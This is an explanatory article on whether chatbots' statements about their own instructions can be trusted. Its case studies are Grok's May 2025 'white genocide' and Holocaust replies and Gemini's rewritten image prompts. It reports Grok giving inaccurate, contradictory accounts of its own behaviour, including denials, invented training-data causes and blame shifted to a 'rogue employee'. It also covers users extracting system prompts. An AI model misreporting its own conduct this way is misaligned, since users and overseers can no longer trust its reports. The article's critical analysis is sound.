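# Chatbots' own statements about their instructions as evidence during incidents

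## What a chatbot can and cannot know about its instructions

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began inserting remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a debunked conspiracy theory, into answers on unrelated subjects. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports the reply Grok gave when Fortune magazine asked for an explanation. According to the reply, Grok's creators had instructed it to accept the story as real, the instruction had overridden its usual process, and an adjustment had since fixed the problem. Part of the reply might paraphrase text that was in Grok's input at the time. Other parts concern what people at xAI did, which may not have appeared in any text available to Grok.

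Replies like this one circulate after most public chatbot failures. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes people, including journalists, who ask a chatbot why it did something and then treat the answer as if it meant anything. A *self-report* is anything a chatbot says about its own instructions, training or reasons. Some self-reports repeat real instructions nearly word for word, others are pure invention, and both can appear in one paragraph in the same confident tone. Telling them apart starts with understanding how a chatbot works.

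### The parts of a deployed chatbot

A chatbot is built around a language model, a program that continues text. The model's behavior depends on its *weights*, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. The developer first trains the model to predict a huge body of text, then to answer questions and follow instructions. After release, the weights normally stay the same from one conversation to the next.

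A chatbot's model writes an answer by taking in text and computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the cycle. Apart from chance in picking tokens, the answer depends only on the model's weights and the text it is given. Events at the company that runs the chatbot can therefore affect an answer only by changing the weights or the text, and such a change can affect the answer even if neither contains a record of it.

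Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, defines a model's *context* in its developer page *Context windows* as all the text the model can reference while generating a response, including the response itself. Anthropic compares context to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training.

Most of the context that a user never sees is the *system prompt*, text that the developer places before the user's message to steer the chatbot. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) calls it the standing instruction layer, which fixes the assistant's identity, tools, output format and rules for refusing. Its instructions generally take priority over the user's. In an example from *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a system prompt forbids copyrighted content, a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, and the model refuses.

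Some companies publish their system prompts, but seldom everything the model reads. Much of the public record is made up of *extracted prompts*, texts that users got from a chatbot and took to be its system prompt. Patsakis and colleagues compared leaked and official prompts for five Claude models and found that the leaked texts were on average 6.6 times as long. The extra material was mostly instructions for using tools.

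The difference arises partly because software assembles the context in layers. In September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about its tool for ending abusive conversations, and it described detailed rules that appear nowhere in the published prompt (*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). When he asked where the rules came from, it answered that its context held a core prompt followed by blocks for whichever features the session had switched on. Other text is added later. The published prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has a placeholder where the software inserts the current date, and it includes a notice to the model that Anthropic may append reminders to the end of a user's message. The conversation is added after that, along with any pages the chatbot finds if it can search.

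The company's staff write and edit the prompts, and its software keeps the old versions, filters answers, suspends accounts and decides which model handles a request. Image products may also use prompt rewriting, in which a language model changes the user's request before the image generator receives it. The chatbot's model sees little of this. For instance, the November 2026 prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes a statement that a user may have chosen a different Claude model and been redirected to Opus 5 by a safety mechanism. The routing software records whether this happened in a given conversation, but the prompt covers only the possibility, so Opus 5 has to allow for both cases.

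### Where a self-report can come from

**Text in the context.** The model can read this text directly, and copying from it is one of the easiest things for a language model to do. Opus 5 can give its name because its system prompt supplies it. The same prompt includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two other models in June 2026. Those events came after the model's training data ends, so, according to the notice, "Claude knows about them only from this notice." Without the notice, the model would have to search to answer accurately about the suspensions.

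**Habits learned in training.** Training shapes every word a model writes, but the model cannot inspect its weights or training data. It can sometimes reproduce a text it saw often enough in training. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about Claude's values that was not in the system prompt. According to Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, Amanda Askell of Anthropic quickly confirmed that the document was part of the model's training, and the company published the full text, over 35,000 tokens, in January 2026. A self-report can therefore be accurate even when nothing in the context supports it. But Weiss's readers could not establish this from the recital alone and needed confirmation from someone who knew what had gone into training.

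Most of what a model learns in training is less clear-cut than a memorized document. A model may reliably decline to discuss a topic because its trainers rewarded declining, even though no written rule forbids it. If a user asks which rule it is following, the model will most likely state one anyway, worded the way rules usually are.

When a chatbot fetches a web page, the page becomes part of its context, and the model can read it as directly as its system prompt. But other people wrote the page, and they may have been joking or describing an older version of the chatbot. In July 2025 xAI disclosed that Grok 4, which has no surname, searched the web when asked for one and picked up a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Willison's *14 posts tagged “grok”* reproduces the line that xAI then added to the prompt, which tells the model that third-party sources cannot be trusted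 on questions about its own identity, behavior or preferences.

Web search can also mislead someone trying to extract a prompt. When a user published what looked like the system prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, Willison noted that the model might have searched for and found the regular Grok 4 prompt instead. He could not tell from outside whether it had.

**Guesswork.** A chatbot guesses when it has nothing to read that would answer the question. Its training data contains many "why" questions with answers, so it can always produce something that resembles an explanation. In August 2025 X briefly suspended Grok's account. Futurism's *Grok Me This* collects the incompatible reasons Grok then gave, including a glitch that had caused posts violating the hate-speech rules, and earlier incidents in July. PC Gamer's *AI chatbot once again transforms from super genius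 into stupid tool* quotes Musk as saying that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended." He called the suspension a dumb error. Musk has an interest in the matter, but the way the system works supports him on this point, since a decision about an account changes neither the model's weights nor its system prompt.

A chatbot's guess can concern an event that never happened. The blogger at AI Weirdness asked ChatGPT to revisit its advice, supposedly given a month earlier, to hire a giraffe as chief executive. There had been no such conversation, and the post is titled "ChatGPT will apologize for anything". Developers try to reduce this kind of guessing. Anthropic, for example, instructs Fable 5.1 to say that it doesn't know when it has no real basis for a figure, name or fact. Such an instruction makes guessing less likely, but it doesn't give the model a way to look up the missing information.

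### The access test

Each claim in a self-report needs its own check of whether the thing claimed was in the model's context, as text, when the model wrote the answer. If it was, the model could have copied it. If not, the claim came from training, inference or a guess, and needs support from another source.

The test applies to one claim at a time because a chatbot's context contains an instruction's wording and its position relative to everything else, but does not normally record who wrote the instruction, whether anyone authorized it, or why it is there.

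A chatbot cannot tell who wrote a message from its role label. In OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, part of the company's documentation for programmers, these labels include system, developer, user and assistant, and they determine whose instructions take precedence. Even messages labelled assistant, which marks the chatbot's own earlier messages, are only presumed to have been generated by the model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) directs Claude to treat someone as an operator (a business that builds a product on the model) or as a user according to their role in the conversation, "not by what kind of entity they are", so an Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt counts as an operator. It also directs Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. This suspicion is justified because, as the Opus 5 prompt points out,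 a user can type text inside tags that claim to be from the company.

A sentence that an engineer added to the system prompt against company rules reaches the model in the same form as one that a committee approved, so the model cannot determine from the text alone whether an instruction was authorized.

A chatbot's instructions sometimes include reasons, but often they don't. Askell and colleagues imagine an airline whose system prompt forbids discussing the weather and gives no reason. They expect Claude to assume a sensible motive, as a new employee would, and comply. Perhaps the airline does not want to seem to be predicting delays. This is a reasonable way to follow instructions. But if a passenger then asks why the chatbot won't talk about the weather and it mentions flight delays, that explanation is an assumption, and the wording of the reply may not show it.

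The word "normally" matters because a developer can write any of these facts into the prompt. The notice about the June 2026 suspension gives dates and a cause, compliance with US export controls. A model that repeats them is copying the notice, so its statement shows what Anthropic wrote. The model cannot check whether Anthropic's account is true.

Time also limits access. The test concerns the context at the moment of the answer, and people usually ask after the incident. If the company has edited the system prompt in between, the model has only the new version and cannot compare it with the old one. A chatbot's claim that "this has since been fixed", which Grok made to Fortune, is therefore weak even when it is correct, because seeing a fix requires both versions.

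A model can also lose access to earlier text within a single conversation. Many models write out reasoning before they answer. In the setup Anthropic describes for developers, the software removes that reasoning from the context when the user starts a new turn. Some chat interfaces also drop the oldest text when the conversation grows long. So when a user asks "why did you say that?", the model may be able to reread its answer but not the reasoning that led to it.

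Passing the test shows only that the model could have copied the instruction. A model with an instruction in its context may still garble it, refuse to repeat it or deny having it.

### Three claims put to the test

A chatbot can know that "I am instructed to say X" is true if the instruction is in its system prompt or elsewhere in its context, and someone who has the prompt can check the claim word for word. The claim can still be wrong, because the model may have found the sentence in a news story or a user's message, or may be describing a habit that no written rule produced. If the chatbot adds "by my creators", it is inferring who wrote the instruction. That inference is reasonable for Grok, because xAI both makes the model and runs the service, but it would be wrong for an airline's chatbot built on Claude, where the airline writes the system prompt.

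A chatbot normally has no basis for saying "an employee added this" about a line in its system prompt. Someone must have added the line, but the claim suggests that one person acted alone, and the context has no edit history. In February 2025, X users noticed that Grok's system prompt, which xAI left open to view, contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported the discovery and the reply of Igor Babuschkin of xAI, who wrote that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation. Grok and anyone else reading the prompt could see the instruction, but the details about the employee and the missing confirmation came from Babuschkin. If Grok had mentioned those details afterwards, the most likely explanation would be that it had searched X and found his posts.

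Of the three statements, *"My training data was over-weighted"* sounds the most expert but has the least evidence to support it. It is a claim about how much emphasis the developer gave some texts during training, which ended before the conversation began. The context contains no inventory of the training data, and the weights do not include a record of how they got their values. The wording is common in articles about machine learning, so a model can produce the sentence whether or not any over-weighting took place.

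### Recitation, explanation and confabulation

A *recitation* is a self-report that claims to repeat or paraphrase text in the model's context. For example, a bookshop chatbot's system prompt might include the line "Recommend our own editions first." If a customer asks about its instructions, the chatbot might reply, "I've been told to recommend the shop's own editions first." The shop can compare that reply with the line in the prompt.

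An *explanation* is a claim about why the chatbot behaved as it did, or who caused the behavior. If the same chatbot adds, "The owner put that in because our own editions earn more," it is describing the owner's motives rather than the text of its instructions. It may be right, but many people would guess the same, and the chatbot knows no more about the owner than they do.

*Confabulation* is a plausible, sincere-sounding account that is invented rather than read from a record. Psychiatrists use the word for patients who fill gaps in memory without intending to deceive. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot leaves poetry out of a list of gift ideas by chance, and the customer asks why. The chatbot answers, "The marketing team took poetry out of my recommendations in March, after some complaints." The team made no such decision, and the prompt doesn't mention poetry.

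Recitation and explanation describe what a self-report claims to be, while confabulation describes how it came about, so the categories overlap. A chatbot can confabulate a recitation by quoting a rule that nobody wrote. It can also give an explanation without confabulating, if the developer wrote the reason into the prompt. An invented account can also turn out to be true. If the marketing team really had dropped poetry in March without telling the chatbot, the chatbot's answer would have been correct but still worthless as evidence, because it would have given the same answer if they had not.

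## What Grok said in May 2025 and what xAI confirmed

Grok gave many accounts of the malfunction, including its reply to Fortune, and some contradict others. xAI did not comment until the evening of the second day, so most of Grok's answers came before there was an official version to repeat. xAI's statement is therefore useful for checking those answers, but only to a limited extent because it is short and vague.

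### From the change to the statement

On 13 May 2025, Musk shared a post whose author claimed that rows of white crosses along a South African road each marked a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok whether that was true. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide*, Grok answered that the crosses commemorate murdered farmers of any race.

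The change came the next morning, Wednesday, 14 May. xAI later said it happened at about 3:15 a.m. "PST" and affected the prompt of the bot that answers posts on X. California was on daylight time, but reporters read the figure as local time, so The New York Times' *Employee's Change Caused xAI's Chatbot to Veer Into South African Politics* (2025) puts the change just after 6 a.m. Eastern.

Users noticed that afternoon. When one asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered and then brought up "white genocide". Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the words "is this true?" and got an answer about South African farmers, she told the Associated Press in a report carried by Newsday (2025). In Gizmodo's tests that day, Grok brought up South Africa in response to a puppy photo but responded normally to a Time magazine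 article and a popular joke about a household budget.

The replies stopped within a few hours on Wednesday, and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. On Thursday, 15 May, reporters questioned both Grok and xAI, but only Grok answered.

xAI posted its statement late that evening, and VentureBeat printed the full text. The company wrote that an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". It added that the change broke its policies and had bypassed its code review, and it promised further checks, round-the-clock monitoring and public prompts.

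### Claims in answers to unrelated questions

Some of Grok's statements about its instructions appeared in replies to people who had not asked about them. Defector's *Elon Musk’s Idiot Chatbot Goes Full Boer* quotes Grok's reply to a user who asked "Are we fucked?", apparently in a thread about spending on digital services rather than ports and railroads. Grok connected the question to the supposed white genocide, which it said it was "instructed to accept as real based on provided facts", and called for looking beyond "mainstream denials". Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* quotes a similar line, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real", from a reply it describes as completely unprompted. Grok also said in that reply that it had to treat "Kill the Boer", an old anti-apartheid song, as racially motivated.

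These are the most telling of Grok's self-reports. Nothing in a question about railroads would lead a model to make up a rule about South Africa. If a model has such a rule in its context, alongside instructions to be skeptical and rely on evidence, it may well mention the rule in the course of following them all. The words "provided facts" also suggest that the context included material on the subject.

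X deleted many of the original replies, and Landymore could not verify all the screenshots in circulation. Most of the surviving replies don't show what time they were posted. The time matters because Grok can search X, and by Wednesday afternoon X was filling up with posts accusing xAI of having programmed the behavior. A confession that Grok volunteered late that day might have repeated those accusations, but only if a search prompted by an unrelated question had returned complaints about Grok itself.

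### Answers to people who asked why

Grok made other statements when users and reporters asked it for an explanation. Crooks and Liars' *LOL White Supremacist Elon Musk Outed By His Own AI Bot* (2025) reproduces one of these, which has five points. In the first, Grok wrote that its creators at xAI had instructed it to treat the genocide claim and the song as "real and racially motivated", and that it had raised them in the reply about HBO because of this instruction.

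The fourth point cites reports on X that Musk may have influenced the instruction, and its source is a post by an account called capitolhunters, stamped 17:57 on 14 May. So Grok had at least one accusation against Musk in its context when it wrote the answer. The fifth point covers the controversy over the off-topic replies and cites an Indian Express page dated 25 March, seven weeks before those replies began. If the date is right, the page can have supported at most the general remark about AI bias at the end of Grok's sentence.

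The first point might therefore be a paraphrase of the prompt, of angry users' posts, or of both, and readers can't tell which from the answer.

CNBC's exchange points more clearly to the second possibility, that Grok built its explanation from outside evidence, as a journalist might. Its reporters had reproduced the malfunction from several X accounts. *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025), CNBC's story as carried by NBC DFW, quotes one of their prompts: "Did someone program Grok to discuss 'white genocide' specifically?" The question contains the accusation, so Grok only had to agree. Grok replied on Wednesday that it "appears I was instructed to address the topic", and referred to several users' posts and to news reports about its behavior. It said the circumstances suggested "a deliberate adjustment in my programming or training data". A model paraphrasing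 a line in its prompt would have no need to offer training data as an alternative.

The same goes for Grok's next claim, that the likely source of the instruction "aligns with Elon Musk's influence, given his public statements on the matter". Anyone could have known about those statements.

xAI's statement later bore out the central claim that someone had instructed Grok. But people with no access to the prompt had worked that out too. Golbeck told the Associated Press that someone had clearly "hard-coded" the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. Two computer scientists interviewed by the news site 404 Media also suspected the system prompt, Platformer reports, since editing it is how one would change a bot's output very quickly with no regard for side effects. A correct answer from Grok is weak evidence that it was reading its instructions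 when outsiders could reach the same answer by looking at its replies.

### The text that Zeynep Tufekci obtained

Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, posted a screenshot of a more specific answer, in which Grok offered "the verbatim instruction I received as part of my system prompt". Defector prints the four-sentence text. The first sentence tells Grok to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to regard farm attacks and the "Kill the Boer" chant as racially motivated. The second acknowledges that the issue is complex but requires Grok to include the perspective in its responses "even if the query is unrelated". The third asks for more primary data and for skepticism toward mainstream accounts that dismiss the claims. The last forbids support for violence or genocide.

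Tufekci herself pointed out that the text could be a hallucination, meaning false output that a model presents as fact. Defector argues that if the text happened to be true, that would be "entirely an accident". This is too strong, because Grok could have copied the text from an instruction in its context. It could have done so only if the altered prompt was still there when she asked.

#### Was the changed prompt still live?

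Defector dates her screenshot to Wednesday, the day of the malfunction, and Platformer's chronology agrees, but no published account gives the hour of her exchange. She had reason to ask only after people noticed the problem that afternoon, and the replies stopped within hours. Her question therefore came either in the last hours of the altered prompt or soon after xAI withdrew it. xAI gave the time the change began to the quarter hour but never said when it ended.

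Grok's own dating of the prompt does not help. Below the quoted text, it added that the prompt had been in its instructions "prior to the interactions on May 14, 2025", an inference that any reader of that day's posts could make. The past tense might suggest that the prompt was already gone, but Grok would also use the past tense if Tufekci had asked about earlier replies.

Tufekci may have asked in time, but nobody has shown that she did. If she asked too late, Grok must have assembled the text from other sources, and its answer to Fortune shows that it could have. In that answer, Grok described the problem as already fixed and many of the replies as removed, but it still wrote, as quoted by Nolan and Smith, that it had been "explicitly directed to accept the narrative" as real and to treat the song as racially motivated. The wording is very close to Tufekci's text. Her screenshot was public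 by then, along with dozens of other quotations from Grok, and a bot that searches X could find all of them. The resemblance doesn't make either answer more reliable, because the later one may be based on the earlier one.

#### Why the text fits, and why that settles little

The text explains the odd form of the off-topic replies better than a simple order to promote the theory would. Its second sentence explains why the subject turned up under posts about baseball and television, and why the replies hedged. The answer to the puppy photo, which Crooks and Liars reprints, gives farm murder figures, then the objections of courts and officials, and then a remark that mainstream sources "can downplay real fears". This matches the instruction, which calls for evidence for one side, an acknowledgment of complexity and criticism of the mainstream.

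Most of the replies described the theory as contested instead of accepting it as real, which fits the text less well, and the reply about HBO mentioned that courts and experts attribute the attacks to general crime. An order to raise the subject even in unrelated answers should also have affected every answer, but Gizmodo got normal answers to two of its test posts. Neither point refutes the text, because models follow instructions imperfectly, especially when other instructions contradict them. Gizmodo also suspected that the joke about the budget was popular enough for Grok to have answered questions about it before.

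A model that had never seen the prompt could have written the same text. By Wednesday evening, users and reporters had described every feature of the replies: the subject, the song, the farm attacks, the hedging and the irrelevance. A model could turn that description into a system prompt by rewriting it as commands. For example, "Grok brings this up when nobody asked" becomes an order to bring it up even if the query is unrelated. Language models' training data includes many published and leaked system prompts, so they can imitate their style. One would therefore expect the text to fit the behavior well whether Grok copied the instruction or inferred it from the behavior.

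Telling the two apart would require a detail that was absent from the complaints and that xAI later confirmed. The sentence about violence was probably not in anyone's complaint, but a model would add that sort of caution without being told to. The request for primary data is a little more distinctive, but Grok told Fortune that seeking "primary evidence" was part of its normal design, so the phrase could have come from its ordinary instructions.

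Landymore reports that Colin Fraser, a data scientist who works on trust and safety at Meta, doubted that the verbatim text was real but thought Grok had used the available evidence to reconstruct what "basically happened". Fraser suspected that the bad instruction had gone to a separate program with access to web and X search, which would then write a "Post Analysis" and insert it into the context of the chatbot that answers users. He pointed to several replies in which Grok had mentioned such an analysis. If so, a user who asked for the chatbot's system prompt would not find the instruction there, even though xAI was steering the answers.

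Fraser's theory would explain Grok's reference to "provided facts". It fits xAI's statement less well, because the company said the change was made to "the Grok response bot's prompt", which most naturally means the instructions to the bot that writes the replies. But the phrase could also cover other text that the software adds, and xAI gave no technical detail that would rule out Fraser's theory.

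### The denials after the fix

During the malfunction, Grok would apologize when users told it that its answers were off-topic, then immediately return to the subject of South Africa, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In one apology, quoted in PinkNews' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot loses it* (2025), it promised to "focus on relevant, verified information going forward". Such promises had no effect on the next reply because apologizing did not change Grok's prompt.

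Grok's explanations changed on Thursday. When CNBC asked again that morning, Grok answered that it "wasn't programmed to give any answers promoting or endorsing harmful ideologies". This may have been accurate for the restored prompt, but it was wrong about the prompt in use on Wednesday.

Grok gave Mediaite a technical explanation the same day, reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025). It attributed the episode to a fine-tuning update, meaning a round of additional training. The update had supposedly "over-weighted" the topic's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words and subjects inside a model, which then misaligned a "proactive context rule". Grok said xAI had fixed the problem by "rebalancing embeddings and tightening triggers". It also said its actual instruction had been to balance statistics on farm attacks with debunking of the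 genocide claim, which is close to the opposite of what it had told users a day earlier.

The Present Age (2025) published another version, in which Grok said it was "not accurate" that its creators had told it to accept the narrative. It blamed an "over-weighted subset of training data" and called the episode "not a deliberate directive from xAI but a bug". Links in the answer show that Grok had retrieved news coverage, including an NDTV article reporting that Grok told users it was "instructed by my creators". Grok therefore had access to its earlier statement when it gave the opposite account.

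The over-weighting explanation was implausible even before xAI commented. The behavior appeared and vanished within a day, which is easy to bring about by changing a line of text and much harder by changing a model's weights. Platformer contrasts this with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that Anthropic released in 2024 and had artificially made obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. To produce it, Anthropic had to find the internal features that represented the bridge and then amplify them, which is far more work than editing a prompt.

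### Grok's claims against xAI's statement

xAI confirmed only that the prompt was changed, when it was changed, and that the change specified how Grok should respond on one subject. It did not name the subject, so even the link to South Africa rests on the timing and the general understanding of what the statement was about. VentureBeat noted that xAI had given no names, specifics, or technical details of what had changed.

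xAI does not appear to have supplied any of this since. It began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub that Thursday, but what it published was the prompt then in use, without the deleted instruction. A sentence that did turn up on GitHub afterwards can mislead people who go looking. NZCity quotes a pull request, a proposed edit, that would have told Grok to "always regard claims of 'white genocide' in South Africa as true". Someone submitted it after xAI had opened the prompts to public suggestions. It is not the instruction of 14 May.

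It is also unknown who changed the prompt. The New York Times and the Associated Press both wrote that xAI had blamed an employee, but xAI's posted text mentions employees only in its promise to ensure that they "can't modify the prompt without review", which implies that one of them did. Gizmodo noticed the omission and suspected Musk, but acknowledged that it had no proof and that staff might have wanted to tilt the bot in his favor after the fact-check of his post about the crosses.

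| What Grok claimed | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction made it raise the subject | Wednesday, in unrelated replies and in answers to users | Confirmed: xAI described a prompt change that directed a specific response |
| The instruction was to accept "white genocide" as real | Wednesday, and Thursday to Fortune | Never settled: xAI named neither the subject nor the position |
| The instruction had the wording in Tufekci's screenshot | Wednesday | Never settled: xAI has not published the wording |
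| Its "creators at xAI" gave the instruction | Wednesday, and Thursday to Fortune | Contradicted if it means the company, which called the change unauthorized; xAI implied that an employee made it |
| Musk was the likely source | Wednesday, to CNBC | Never settled |
| It "wasn't programmed" to promote such ideas | Thursday morning, to CNBC | Contradicted for Wednesday |
| A fine-tuning update or over-weighted training data caused the replies | After the fix, to Mediaite and in the answer in The Present Age | Contradicted: xAI located the change in the prompt |
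| xAI fixed the problem by late 14 May | Thursday, to Mediaite | Never settled by xAI, which gave no time; reporters saw the replies stop that day |
| An employee changed the prompt without permission | After xAI's statement | Matches the statement, which Grok could by then read |

Readers took Grok's phrase "instructed by my creators" (fourth row) to mean that xAI, or Musk, had decided on a policy. xAI denied having decided on one. It has an obvious interest in denying it, but Grok could not tell from its prompt whether anyone had approved the instruction.

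The last row shows how quickly Grok's account changed to match the available text. After xAI published its statement, a user asked Grok whether it had been put in timeout, and it answered that "some rogue employee at xAI tweaked my prompts without permission on May 14". The claim came from xAI, but the phrase "rogue employee" does not appear in the company's statement. Marlow Stern of Rolling Stone then asked whether the rogue employee was Musk. VentureBeat reports that Grok said it highly doubted this because Musk "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". A day earlier, Grok had told CNBC that the instruction probably reflected Musk's influence. In between, it had received no information about who wrote the instruction, only xAI's statement that the change was unauthorized.

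### The Holocaust answers

A second controversy began on Thursday, before the first had ended. When asked how many Jews the Nazis killed, Grok gave the figure of about six million, then wrote that it was "sceptical of these figures without primary evidence" (Kassam, 2025, *Musk's AI firm blames error for its Holocaust scepticism*). It added that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives" (The Independent, 2025), but condemned the genocide.

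When users asked Grok to explain its skepticism, it cited an "unauthorized change to my programming on May 14, 2025", which it said was corrected by the following day (Mediaite, *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial*, 2025). In another reply, printed by The Guardian (2025), Grok wrote that the claim of denial "seems to stem from" a programming error on 14 May, and that xAI had corrected the error and blamed a rogue employee.

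Two headlines attribute the "programming error" explanation to xAI, but the articles themselves attribute it to Grok and quote Grok's replies on X. The headline on Kassam's article in the Guardian's print edition credits "Musk's AI firm", and the other is BOOM's *xAI Blames Glitch After Grok Echoes Holocaust, Far-Right Conspiracies*. The Decoder wrote on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the Holocaust answer was connected with the unauthorized change. The explanation therefore came only from Grok, and the headlines presented a chatbot's guess as an admission by the company.

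Taken as a guess, Grok's explanation of its Holocaust answer has a timing problem. The off-topic replies had stopped on Wednesday, which suggests that xAI had withdrawn the altered prompt by then, and The Decoder reports that the company restored the previous version. Grok gave the Holocaust answer on Thursday. An instruction no longer in the context could not have shaped it, unless xAI had removed only part of the change. Grok's replies also reuse terms from xAI's statement ("unauthorized", "May 14"), which was about a specific response on a single political topic.

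The Decoder thought a connection was possible, because the text in Tufekci's screenshot told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives and might have affected its answers about other history. But that text is unconfirmed, and it had probably been removed before the reply. The prompt that xAI put on GitHub that Thursday is a simpler candidate for the cause. It contained the lines "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." The New York Times found that Grok was similarly wary of mainstream sources when it answered a question about the actor Timothée Chalamet's career, and judged that the bot seemed to be working as intended in such replies. If the ordinary prompt produced the Holocaust answer, no employee had to break a rule, and Grok's explanation shifted the blame from xAI's approved instructions to an intruder.

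Grok did not keep to that explanation either. In another reply, quoted by Futurism (2025), it defended the original answer as "nuanced, not skeptical" and in line with historical debates, though that answer had used the word "sceptical" about the death toll.

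## How Gemini users obtained rewritten image prompts

Grok's users were asking about text that people at xAI had written. Image tools can also use hidden text that a language model writes just before the picture appears. In February 2024, users of Gemini, Google's chatbot, tried to find out what this text said after a new feature for drawing people gave strange results. Anchorage Daily News' *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) describes a viral post on X in which Gemini appeared to answer a request for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" with four non-white men in colonial dress, including a Black man, an Asian man and a Native American man wearing a headdress. Other users posted images of multiracial Nazis. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

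### From the user's words to the picture

Prompt rewriting is easiest to follow in DALL·E 3, the image generator that OpenAI built into ChatGPT, because *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) printed a rewritten prompt. When Baum and Villasenor asked for "a group of rich people", a language model expanded the request into a paragraph about a "diverse group of elegantly dressed people" in front of a mansion. It added the diversity as well as details such as diamond necklaces, a fountain and late-afternoon sun. The image generator then drew its picture from that paragraph.

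Most rewriting adds detail unrelated to diversity, because a short request leaves almost everything about a picture open and image generators do better with detailed prompts. But when a request doesn't describe the people in it, the generator follows patterns it learned in training. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female and young, so the company adjusted the rewriting step to describe a wider variety of people.

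Developers can add diversity terms at more than one stage. In ChatGPT, the chat model wrote the expanded request, and OpenAI steered that model through the system prompt. OpenAI also tried having a second language model rewrite the result. This raised the score on the company's own test from 64.0 to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched without the second rewrite to keep the system fast and simple. In the earlier DALL·E 2, which had no chat model, OpenAI's system added words to users' requests.

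The image generator's training also affects who appears in the pictures. Baum and Villasenor asked for "a successful person" 20 times. None of the rewritten requests mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, yet every picture showed what looked like a young white man. A picture alone is therefore weak evidence of what the rewritten request contained.

If the user then asks the chatbot what happened, the chat model can read the user's message, its system prompt and its own earlier output. It can also read the expanded request if it wrote that request or if the software copied it into the conversation. It can't read words that a later stage added, and it can see the picture only if the software feeds the picture back to it.

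### What Gemini's replies contained

Some of the evidence appeared without anyone asking for it. Know Your Meme's *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection* (2024) collects screenshots in which Gemini introduced its images with the word "diverse", which users had not typed. A request for American revolutionaries brought images "featuring diverse American revolutionaries", and a request for a soldier from Oliver Cromwell's army brought "diverse soldiers". The word may have come from a rewritten request, an instruction in the context, or a tendency learned in training.

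One exchange came closer to exposing a rewritten request. On 21 February, an X user named Alex Kolicich posted a screenshot of his request for an image of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. Gemini declined to draw them but offered a text description "that incorporates the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", although the request in the screenshot mentions neither. It then described eight people, including Asian, Caucasian and Hispanic members, with a balance of genders.

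The description reads like an expanded image request that went to the user instead of the image generator. The words "you mentioned" would make sense if Google's software had added diversity terms to Kolicich's message, because a model treats any text in the user's turn as the user's own words.

Kolicich may also have typed the words himself. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) preserves a comment from Community Notes, X's system for letting users add corrections to posts. The commenter took the phrase as a sign that the original request had asked for diversity, and pointed out that the message box in the screenshot was open for editing. The words "Cancel" and "Update" do appear beside the request. Someone could ask for a diverse group, get a reply, then edit the request and take a screenshot before sending the new version. Nobody has shown that Kolicich did this, and the other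 screenshots make it quite believable that Gemini mentioned diversity unprompted. But it is impossible to tell from the screenshot which request Gemini was answering.

*Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (Ars Technica, 2024) reports that another user claimed on X to have persuaded Gemini to explain how the system worked, but it neither names the user nor quotes the reply. The article describes the account as consistent with how system prompts work, and concludes that Gemini "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" before the request reaches the image generator. The reply raises the same difficulty as the text that Tufekci got from Grok, since anyone who had seen the pictures could have worked out such a rule, and OpenAI's use of a similar technique had been public knowledge since 2022.

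At least one rule that Gemini stated did not match its behavior. In a screenshot described in Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*, a user asked for a picture of a white family. Gemini refused, citing its "guidelines" and saying it was unable to generate images that specify ethnicity or race. When asked for a Black family, it produced a picture of a young Black couple meditating in a living room. Gemini may still have had some guideline about stereotypes.

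### Why a rewritten request is better evidence than a rule

If the chat model wrote the expanded request, the text was in its context and may still have been there when the user asked. The user can also compare the text with the image, because such a request is full of arbitrary details. A model that was guessing could easily produce "include a range of ethnicities", but it would be unlikely to produce a laughing mechanic in overalls who matches the third of four pictures. A match is much weaker evidence if the software has fed the picture back to the model, because the model could describe the picture and present the description as the prompt.

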